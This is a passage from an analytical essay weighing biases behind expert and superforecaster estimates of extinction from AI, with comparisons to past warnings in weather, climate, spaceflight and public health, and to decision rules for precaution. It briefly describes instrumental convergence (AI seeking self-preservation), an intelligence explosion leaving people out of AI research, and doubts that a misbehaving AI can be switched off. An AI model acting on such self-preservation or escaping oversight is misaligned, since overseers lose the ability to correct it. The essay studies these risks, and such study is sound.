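People who have spent years trying to prevent a disaster may find it hard to conclude that the disaster is unlikely, because that would make their work seem less important. The tournament's organisers reported that 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. If a sense of mission keeps estimates high, they should stay high even when there is good news. In the 2023 project, though, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. A sense of mission can also lower estimates, because someone who joined an AI company to help cure diseases has a similar reason not to conclude that the work endangers everyone.

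About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible and have long worried about AI. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and through blogs and Twitter.

When friends read the same books and discuss them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The tournament had 32 AI experts. If the errors of every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 32 would be only about as reliable as the average of two independent opinions. Shared errors could make the average too high or too low, because a close community reinforces whichever view it already holds. Many of the superforecasters knew each other too, so their errors may also be correlated.

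An investigator could test whether the community raised the estimates by comparing equally knowledgeable experts inside and outside it. The closest available comparison is with the panel that the institute later recruited from a wider range of fields. That panel gave lower estimates of AI catastrophe, which suggests that recruitment matters, but the two groups also answered differently worded questions in different years.

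### Money and attention

Dramatic claims can attract readers to a book, donors to a charity and investors to a company. If this incentive raises estimates, people with more to gain from attention should give higher figures than equally well-informed people with less to gain. The heads of AI companies make bolder forecasts than most experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected several to compare with its panel's answers. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. By then, the best systems still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in a test of simple computer use. Dario Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and this deadline has not yet passed. The panel badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics,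 so a forecast well above the panel's isn't necessarily hype.

Those forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. A company has less to gain from saying that its product might kill everyone, because that also invites lawsuits and regulation. Publicity is an even less likely explanation of the 3%. The tournament's participants worked in mostly anonymous teams, and the published figure is a median, so a high answer would not have brought anyone public attention.

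Money also gives people who build AI a reason to believe it is safe. A researcher with a large salary and company shares might feel obliged to give them up if she decided that her work had a 20% chance of killing everyone. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* compares people inside and outside the industry, using the University College London survey, on a question in which AI companies have a clear interest. Among respondents in the AI industry, 25% thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI answered much as the public did. Views do follow interests here, but the gap is only a few percentage points, and the question was about policy rather than danger.

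Who joins and who leaves AI companies can affect the average risk estimate among their staff as much as pay does. Some researchers leave because they find the risk intolerable, as Jacob Coxon did, which lowers the average among those who remain. Others join because they are worried and hope to influence what the company does, which raises it. Nobody has counted both groups, so the net effect is unknown.

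### Inside knowledge or group bias

Staff at AI companies disagree with academics about how fast AI will improve, and it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from bias and how much from differences in knowledge. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The interviews were mainly about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds successively better AI until the process no longer needs people.

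Twenty of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. They also more often expected an obstacle that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove, while company researchers mostly thought steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research.

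The interviewees offered competing explanations, which the lead author summarises in a later essay (Field 2026, in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*). One is that company staff have watched progress from the inside. A researcher who had left one of the companies recalled hearing arguments years earlier that progress would stall, then seeing them turn out to be false. Other interviewees said that "deep believers" leave universities to work at the companies, or that the companies exaggerate to please investors.

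Academics face their own pressures. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. A doctoral student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding.

We would expect company staff to be more convinced of AI risk than academics if they have seen better evidence, but also if people who already believe in the risk take jobs at the companies and then talk mostly to each other. The difference is about equally likely under both explanations, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

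Two further observations could help to show whether insiders' views reflect inside knowledge or their interests. One is whether later events prove them right. According to Field, some of the milestones that interviewees suggested as signs of rapid progress have since been reached. This favours the view that insiders know what AI can do, but not that they know whether people could control it. The other is what people believe after they leave, when they still remember what they saw but may no longer have the same interests. The four former employees had mixed views, but four people are too few to settle anything, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

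The interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through recommendations or contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for similar divisions in its much larger panel and found few. It compared the AI progress forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence that profession does not largely determine a person's forecast. It is weaker evidence about staff at the leading companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five such firms, and a distinctive view among those 20 might not show up in the industry group's median.

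### The fear of a false alarm

The academics' fear of seeming like crackpots is an example of a more general problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that embarrassment stops people from responding to the danger of AI. His main evidence was a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, who piped what looked like smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported it 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they each sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

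In another version, three real participants sat together, and five of eight such groups did not report the smoke. If each person had behaved as they would have alone, about 98% of groups would have reported it. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to people trying to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and mistaking the others' calm for a sign of safety. He thought a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know they can leave without embarrassment. He expected no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so he thought people who wait for one would wait until it is too late.

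Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond, but not that it paralyses them. She pointed out that real fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even with an alarm ringing. Societies usually respond to dangers without a single decisive signal. Evidence accumulates, and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Grace therefore expected concern about AI to grow gradually.

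Events since then fit Grace's account better. Field reports that by August 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement saying that the companies could be close to automating AI research and asking the US government to support work on ways to pace it. No single event had suddenly made concern respectable. The shift also suggests that embarrassment now has less influence inside the companies, where interviewees said that senior staff encouraged discussion of such concerns.

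Embarrassment clearly affects what people say and do, but it is less clear whether it changes the probabilities they give in private. It may, since participants who stayed in the room reportedly said that the smoke probably wasn't smoke. A survey organiser could test this by telling a random half of the experts that their names would appear beside their answers. Lower figures from the named half would probably reflect fear of ridicule, and higher ones a wish for attention or approval.

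What a person loses by raising a false alarm can be very different from what society loses. Suppose society loses 1 unit from a false alarm and 99 from a missed threat. Society would want a warning whenever the probability of the threat exceeds 1%. A young academic might lose 10 units of reputation by raising a false alarm, but only 1 by saying nothing about a real danger, since most of her colleagues will have missed it as well. If she considers only her own interests, she will keep quiet unless the probability exceeds 91%. An employee of a safety charity might lose 1 unit by raising a false alarm that all his colleagues shared, and 9 by dismissing a danger that his donors believe in. If he too considers only his own interests, he will speak up whenever the probability exceeds 10%.

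The same person can face pressure both to raise and to lower her estimate of AI risk. A safety researcher at an AI company may own shares that would lose value if the public became alarmed, work with people who would think her naive if she gave a low estimate, and hope for a university job where a high estimate would count against her. Knowing her employer is not enough to tell which of these matters most to her.

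Fear of ridicule should lower short-range estimates more than long-range ones. Someone who predicts a disaster by 2030 may have to live with the embarrassment of being wrong, but nobody now in mid-career will have to defend a forecast for 2100. This difference could help explain why, as Karger and colleagues found, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. People who wrongly dismissed the risk of extinction would also face no blame, because nobody would be left to blame them.

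### Unfamiliar arguments

People may also underestimate a danger because they have never heard the case for it. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to see whether this explains why some are unconcerned. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Although the respondents were trained in machine learning, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

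The least concerned respondents knew the fewest of these concepts. One concept was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents less familiar with it, 41% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it at least fairly well. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

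The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of that correlation could have come from the safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field attended, who made up 9% of the sample and were far more worried than everyone else. If they also scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, the difference between them and the rest would produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

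The influence could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are more likely to believe in astrology, but learning the term wouldn't convert most people who doubt it. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. Someone sceptical of AI risk could use that result to argue that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work, and that argument would be no better or worse than Field's.

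An experiment can separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts and then asked for their opinions again. Three texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and they had only a few minutes' reading. The typical sceptic in the 2023 project spent much longer on it, 80 hours, and the sceptics' median still remained almost unchanged.

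In Field's survey, respondents in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, as one would expect if commercial interest biased their answers. But fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be chance. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

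### Habits from short questions

A typical forecasting question stays open for months, and in that time governments usually survive and wars usually don't start, so a superforecaster does well by assuming that things will stay much as they are. Someone who applies the same assumption to a new technology and a deadline of 2100 will expect too little change and, if the danger comes from change, too little danger.

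If so, superforecasters should be least accurate where change is fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the first three rounds of its panel, superforecasters and experts differed on 30% of the forecasts about AI progress, and superforecasters expected less progress in 86% of those cases. Superforecasters had also been more surprised than experts by the AI results that came in after the tournament.

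But assuming little change was not a mistake in general, since the no-change algorithm performed competitively across the tournament's resolved questions. The habit probably lowered superforecasters' 2022 estimates of AI progress. They now expect AI milestones sooner than they did then, but we can't tell from this whether the habit still lowers their estimates of extinction risk.

### How far to lower the 3%

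A reader who accepts that selection raised the experts' figure still has to decide by how much. If selection accounts for half the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, the corrected figure depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or as a ratio, and both are reasonable. As a difference, the gap is 2.62 percentage points, and removing half of it leaves 1.69%. As a ratio, the gap is 7.9, and removing half of it means dividing 3% by the square root of 7.9, which leaves 1.07%. A precaution with an action threshold of 1% is worth taking on either figure, but one with a threshold of 1.5% is worth taking only if the figure is 1.69%.

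This calculation assumes that the superforecasters' 0.38% is free of bias. If their habits had halved their figure, the right baseline would be 0.76%, and removing half of the experts' excess over that baseline would leave an estimate of 1.88%.

Nobody knows whether half is the right share. Clancy tried to measure it with a risk unrelated to AI. In the tournament, the experts' figure for extinction by nuclear war was 7.4 times the superforecasters'. If that gap is pure pessimism and the AI experts share it, their 3% for extinction by AI should be divided by 7.4, which gives 0.41%. But if the superforecasters are too optimistic about nuclear war, and equally so about AI, their 0.38% should be multiplied by 7.4, which gives 2.8%. Either correction removes nearly all of the disagreement about AI, but the method doesn't show which one is right.

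Measuring selection's share directly would require knowing what the experts would have said if they had never chosen the field. Researchers could ask several thousand students for their estimates, wait many years for some of them to become experts, and ask again. If the future experts had given high figures from the start, selection would explain them. If their figures rose later, either what they learned or the people around them could have caused the change.

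Even a precise answer would not show how much of the excess is error. People sometimes enter a field because they noticed a real problem before others did. Residents who call an engineer about a gas leak are a highly selected group, since the first to smell gas are the most likely to call, but that is no reason to assume the pipe is sound. When the origin of a belief is suspect, the reader should rely more on other evidence, which may or may not point to a lower figure.

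Clancy, who was writing mainly about engineered diseases, gave the superforecasters about a three-in-four chance of being right. Applying those weights to the AI figures gives an average of 1.04%.

| Possible bias | Direction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people choose to study the risk | Raises experts' estimates | Moderate that worry extends to unrelated risks; weak that the worried are the ones in error |
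| Sense of mission | Raises estimates among people who work on the risk; may lower them among people who build AI | Weak, and the concerned participants in 2023 did respond to good news |
| Shared social circles | Strengthens whatever the group already believes | Good that many experts had such ties; weak that these raised the 3% |
| Attention and commercial gain from dramatic claims | Raises public claims | Weak for company leaders' forecasts of AI progress; almost none for anonymous estimates of extinction |
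| Commercial and career interest in building AI | Lowers estimates | Weak, with small differences between industry and academia |
| Embarrassment at raising a false alarm | Lowers what people say, and perhaps what they believe | Good in experiments with smoke; mostly anecdotal for AI |
| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Lowers sceptics' estimates | Weak, and 80 hours of study left the sceptics' median almost unchanged |
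| Habits learned on short-run questions | Lowers superforecasters' estimates | Moderate for AI progress up to 2025; untested for extinction |

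## Checking against warnings in other fields

It is unclear from AI experts' motives and social circles which way they err, but a critic can still argue that experts who warn of harm usually exaggerate. There are no outcomes for AI extinction to test that claim against, but there are in other fields, including weather, climate, spaceflight and public health.

### Rain

The clearest case of overstatement comes from a company, The Weather Channel. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of forecasts on the company's website with the weather at 42 places in the United States. The site gave a 20% chance of rain or snow for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained or snowed only 5.5% of those times. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so most of the exaggeration was in the small probabilities.

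Bickel and Kim suspect that the software caused the bias. The company's meteorologists changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the percentages to fit. The program seems to have treated all chances below 30% as nearly equivalent, because they all counted as dry. Bickel and Kim do not mention the obvious motive of avoiding blame, since people blame a forecaster when they get soaked but hardly notice when they carry an umbrella for nothing. Both explanations could be true, but a critic who saw only the bias would probably have blamed the motive without checking the software.

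Bickel and Kim still say the meteorologists added considerable skill. The forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which people rarely edited, were less accurate than quoting how often it rains. Experts can therefore improve forecasts and still overstate small probabilities.

### Rising seas

Climate scientists, like AI researchers, have been accused of alarmism, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed comparisons between observations and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank much faster than the models had simulated. The IPCC's first report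 erred in the other direction, predicting more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed. But underestimates were more common, a tendency the paper calls "erring on the side of least drama".

"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?", a 2013 paper by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, attributes climate scientists' tendency to underpredict mainly to the value they place on restraint, which leads them to demand stronger evidence for dramatic conclusions than for undramatic ones. Public criticism also pushes scientists toward caution. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole formed, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan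 Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often worse than the figures in IPCC reports.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Several of the comparisons use the same sea-level and temperature records, so they aren't independent. The climate-science blog RealClimate (2019) was unconvinced, arguing that the examples reveal a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The IPCC's 2007 report fits that interpretation. It projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because there was no reliable model of it. Soon afterwards, some scientists gave estimates as high as two metres.

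Neither explanation applies well to the 3% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The experts had no model of extinction, so the figure can't be the result of a model leaving out parts that nobody knew how to calculate. Brysse and colleagues suspect that caution is strongest when a group has to agree on a report, but the 3% is the median of individual answers.

### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) gives the figures from Feynman's appendix to the commission's report. NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while the engineers Feynman asked put it at about 1 in 100.

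The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two of those flights killed their crews. If every flight was equally risky, the probability of exactly two losses is 24% using the engineers' estimate and just under one in a million using the managers'. The record therefore supports the engineers' estimate over the managers' by a factor of about 260,000.

Hindsight may have raised the engineers' estimate, since Feynman asked them after the accident. But engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals that failed, had warned of a catastrophe in a memo six months before it. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, until NASA officials objected to a delay and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

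The case is a poor guide to how often worried experts are right, because people remember it for the disaster, and cases where engineers feared a failure that never happened don't become famous. The split between worried engineers and confident managers also doesn't match AI. Dario Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, has given a far higher figure than 3%.

### Counting the false alarms

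It is easy to pick a single case that supports a given answer, so it is better to count many. Hansen and Tickner (2013) did this for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called needless regulation of a health or environmental risk. They found 88 and checked each against reviews by international bodies, national agencies or, failing those, scientific journals. A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

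| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Vaccination against swine flu in 1976 |

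Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their count supports only the narrower conclusion that most of the 88 accusations of needless regulation they reviewed were wrong or unproven. Most of these cases came from a few books, largely by critics of regulation, rather than from a random sample of warnings, so the study tested the critics more than the people who gave the warnings. Estimating how often warnings are false would require a list that also included true warnings nobody disputed and false ones nobody criticised.

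The definition also excludes some plainly false warnings. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but governments had never restricted the vaccine, so the scare does not count. This exclusion makes sense in a study of regulation, but an assessment of whether warnings tend to be true should include the scare.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study's criteria could label a risk "real" without demonstrated harm. For example, they could treat regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values. This mistakes a safety margin for evidence and would make false alarms look rarer than they are. The undecided cases affect the estimate even more. Of the 32 cases classified as either real risks or false positives, only one in eight was a false positive. If all the undecided and unregulated cases were also false alarms, the share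 would be 63%.

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources* magazine of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, describes a study that started from warnings instead of accusations. Mazur examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, old enough for later research to have settled many of them. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agency or a campaign group. They were no more or less likely to be true when sources or journalists tried to increase the coverage.

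Mazur's result about publicity does not support critics who treat the attention given to AI risk as a sign that the risk is exaggerated. His result about sources is harder to apply because, although many of the people who warn about AI are scientists at recognised institutions, an estimate of the chance of extinction is not an ordinary research finding.

### What a false alarm costs

The 1976 swine flu warning was a false alarm, but the decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable. In January of that year, a new strain resembling the deadly flu of 1918 infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Hansen and Tickner report that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. The experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and he requested $135 million to do it. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If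 vaccination could prevent a loss of that size, it was worthwhile as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5%, ignoring inflation and side effects.

The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, was more common among vaccinated people. Lawsuits probably doubled the direct federal cost of around $100 million. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly debated the idea.

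False alarms may also make people ignore later warnings. Tornadoes are a good test because about 74% of US tornado warnings were false alarms in the five years before the study *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal.

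Later surveys disagree about whether lost trust is the reason. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. But residents did not know how common false alarms were, and nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at only 1 or 2 out of 10. A ratio that people had not noticed seems unlikely to have weakened their trust, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues note that research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found no loss of response either.

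The National Weather Service nevertheless set out to reduce false alarms, and IDA, a US research institute, found that the service had met this goal since 2011. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning without becoming more skilful, so they missed more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that such a change saves no lives overall, because the harm from missing more storms roughly cancels the benefit of fewer false alarms.

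When false alarms reduce trust, that loss is part of their cost and raises the probability of danger needed to justify a warning. Suppose a needless warning costs 1 unit and a miss costs 999, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. If each false alarm also makes people 1% less likely to heed the next real warning, its cost rises to about 11 units and the threshold to 1.1%. Warnings about AI are most likely to reduce trust when they include a date. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone by 2030 will look wrong in 2031, even if they gave it only a 10% chance, and the public may then pay less attention to warnings about lesser dangers from AI.

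### What pushes estimates up or down

Differences in the personal consequences of each error explain some of these cases. NASA's managers faced certain criticism for a delay and only possible criticism for an accident. Its ozone scientists suffered for a false alarm, and Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable episode in which environmentalists attacked scientists for understating a threat. Weather forecasters probably have more to fear from a miss. People who estimate AI risk face pressure in both directions, depending on where they work, so we can't infer from these pressures whether the 3% is likely to be too high or too low.

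Fast feedback should reduce bias, but only if forecasters use it. The Weather Channel could have compared its 20% forecasts with the weather every day, yet it overstated the chance of rain. When disasters are rare, a run of early successes can also make a risk look smaller than it is. The *Challenger* disaster happened on the Shuttle's 25th flight. Even with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe, so those successes were almost no evidence for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Survival so far is similarly weak evidence against the experts' 3% estimate.

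A warning can also lead people to prevent the harm it predicts, which removes the evidence that it was right. A 1996 US government review found that acid rain had damaged mountain spruce forests and that the damage might spread if pollution did not fall. If governments had cut the pollution early enough, the forests would have stayed healthy and the warning might have looked foolish. Rain forecasts do not have this problem, because the precautions people take do not change the weather. The swine flu warning could also be checked, because the disease failed to return anywhere in the world, including places where people had not been vaccinated.

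We cannot make that kind of comparison for AI risk. If developers slow down and no catastrophe follows, we will not be able to observe what would have happened if they had carried on. Supporters could say the slowdown worked, critics could say it was unnecessary, and we could not tell from the outcome who was right.

### Choosing the comparison

The share of warnings that prove right depends heavily on which warnings we count. A reference class is a group of past cases that someone uses to estimate a new one, and the cases in this section provide several.

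| Reference class | Share that proved right |
|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's real risks and false positives | 88% |
| The same, counting undecided and unregulated cases as false | 37% |
| Mazur's health controversies, 1948–1971 | 58% |
| US tornado warnings, about 2010 to 2014 | 26% |
| Same-day forecasts of a 20% chance of rain or snow | 5.5% |
| Past warnings of human extinction | 0% |

The last row had to be zero, because nobody would be alive to record a warning that came true. A sceptic who chooses that class for comparison has decided the answer before looking at any evidence. A worried person who compares AI researchers with the Thiokol engineers has done the same, since the *Challenger* case is famous because the engineers were right.

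None of these percentages can replace the experts' 3%, because most of the warnings were yes-or-no claims rather than probabilities.

The ratio between stated probabilities and actual frequencies in other fields might carry over to AI. The 20% rain forecasts were 3.6 times too high, and dividing a 3% chance of extinction by 3.6 gives 0.8%. The Shuttle's actual rate of loss was about 1.5 times the engineers' estimate, and multiplying 3% by 1.5 gives 4.5%. The managers' estimate was nearly 1,500 times too low, and the same correction would give an impossible chance above 100%. The corrections differ because each reflects particular people, tools and incentives, and the cases don't show which of those also apply to AI experts.

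A reader can limit this freedom by deciding what a comparable case must share with AI risk before learning how the cases ended. Reasonable requirements would be a small stated probability, forecasters who know the technology, and a disaster without precedent. Hardly any resolved cases meet all three. Dropping the last requirement lets in the Shuttle engineers, whose estimate was roughly right. A much wider range of people who predicted disaster would qualify if forecasters didn't need technical knowledge of the danger.

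## Deciding when to err toward alarm

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can tell whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth. The philosopher Huw Price proposes the rule "big bang, low bar", which means that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price was responding in 2023 to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and urged attention to the harm AI was already doing. He takes no side on how likely extinction is, but he objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule it out so firmly.

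Under Price's rule, someone who says extinction by AI isn't worth discussing needs a much better case than someone who wants to look into it. Similarly, an emergency room doctor will examine a patient with chest pain on slight evidence of a heart attack, but needs strong evidence before sending that patient home.

Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher. Even if they had exaggerated a thousandfold, the true figure would still be 38 times the limit. We can therefore conclude that the risk deserves serious study without settling the dispute between the two groups.

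The rule's low bar for investigating a danger doesn't show that the danger is probable or justify any particular remedy. Hospitals will record a patient's heart rhythm on slight evidence but need stronger evidence to operate, because the threshold for acting depends on the risks and burdens of the response as well as the severity of the disease. Similarly, passengers accept the aviation figure of one accident in 10 million flights because flying is useful and making it safer would take money and time. The risk they should accept from AI depends on its benefits and on what making it safer would require.

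### What the eightfold gap changes

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it would save 24 million lives in expectation if the risk is 3%, and about 3 million if the risk is 0.38%. Both groups should want the measure if its costs are equivalent to fewer than 3 million lives, and neither should if they are equivalent to more than 24 million. The dispute changes the decision only when the costs fall between those two values.

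This is a form of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls breakeven analysis. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. An official can approve it without knowing where in that range the benefits lie.

Most costs are measured in money, so comparing them with lives requires a price for a life. If the same money could save lives elsewhere at $5,000 each, the disputed range runs from $15 billion to $120 billion. If society would pay $1 million to save a life, the range runs from $3 trillion to $24 trillion. The choice of price changes the answer by a factor of 200, far more than the choice between the two groups of forecasters.

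The range is much wider when people disagree more. The concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 project ended with medians of 20% and 0.12% respectively, for an outcome somewhat broader than extinction. If we treat that outcome as the death of nearly everyone, cutting the risk by a tenth saves an expected total of about 160 million lives at 20% and just under a million at 0.12%. At $5,000 a life, the two groups should disagree about any such measure that costs between about $5 billion and $800 billion.

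The share of the risk that a measure removes, here a tenth, is usually as uncertain as the probability itself. A measure that removes a tenth of a 0.38% risk saves as many lives as one that removes a seventy-ninth of a 3% risk. The two uncertainties are also connected. Some sceptics in the 2023 project gave low estimates because they expected society to notice the danger and respond. If the measure is part of that response, their estimates already include its benefit, and they would have to estimate how much higher the risk would be without it.

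### Stating an estimate and a tolerance

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 national security specialists, most of them current or former US officials, how likely they thought a disaster was and, separately, how much risk they would accept. The project is partly named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead.

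Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. About a quarter (26%) said at least 10%, but most gave lower figures. They also said how much risk of catastrophe society should tolerate in exchange for the benefits of leading the world in AI. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1%, and 26% set it at 5% or more, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

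Only 56 people gave concrete answers both about how high the risk is and about the highest risk they would accept. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 39% put it in a lower one, and 16% chose the same range for both. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, combines the first and last groups and reports that 61% saw the risk as "at or above" their limit. But a person who chose the same range twice could think the risk is above or below their limit. The answers therefore don't show that most respondents think the risk exceeds what they would accept, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their discussion that most do.

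How much caution a person wants depends on both how likely they think disaster is and how much risk they would accept. Someone who estimates a 2% chance and would accept 1% has a reason to slow down, while someone who estimates 10% and would accept 20% does not, despite thinking disaster five times as likely.

A stated tolerance for risk is still a threshold for one choice, in this case whether to pursue AI leadership. Respondents who estimate the risk to be below that limit can consistently want more safety tests, and those who estimate it to be above the limit have not thereby endorsed a halt.

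The percentages deserve little weight as evidence of what the profession thinks. The organisers recruited through professional networks and referrals, which probably attracted people who already thought AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, supported the work. Experts also have no special authority over the tolerance, because knowing how AI works may help someone estimate a probability but not decide how much risk other people should bear. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that governments have yet to agree on risk limits for AI and argues that setting them requires democratic deliberation.

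### What precaution gives up

Sunstein writes that if we eliminate the worst cases associated with AI, we also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He is discussing the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts the available ones.

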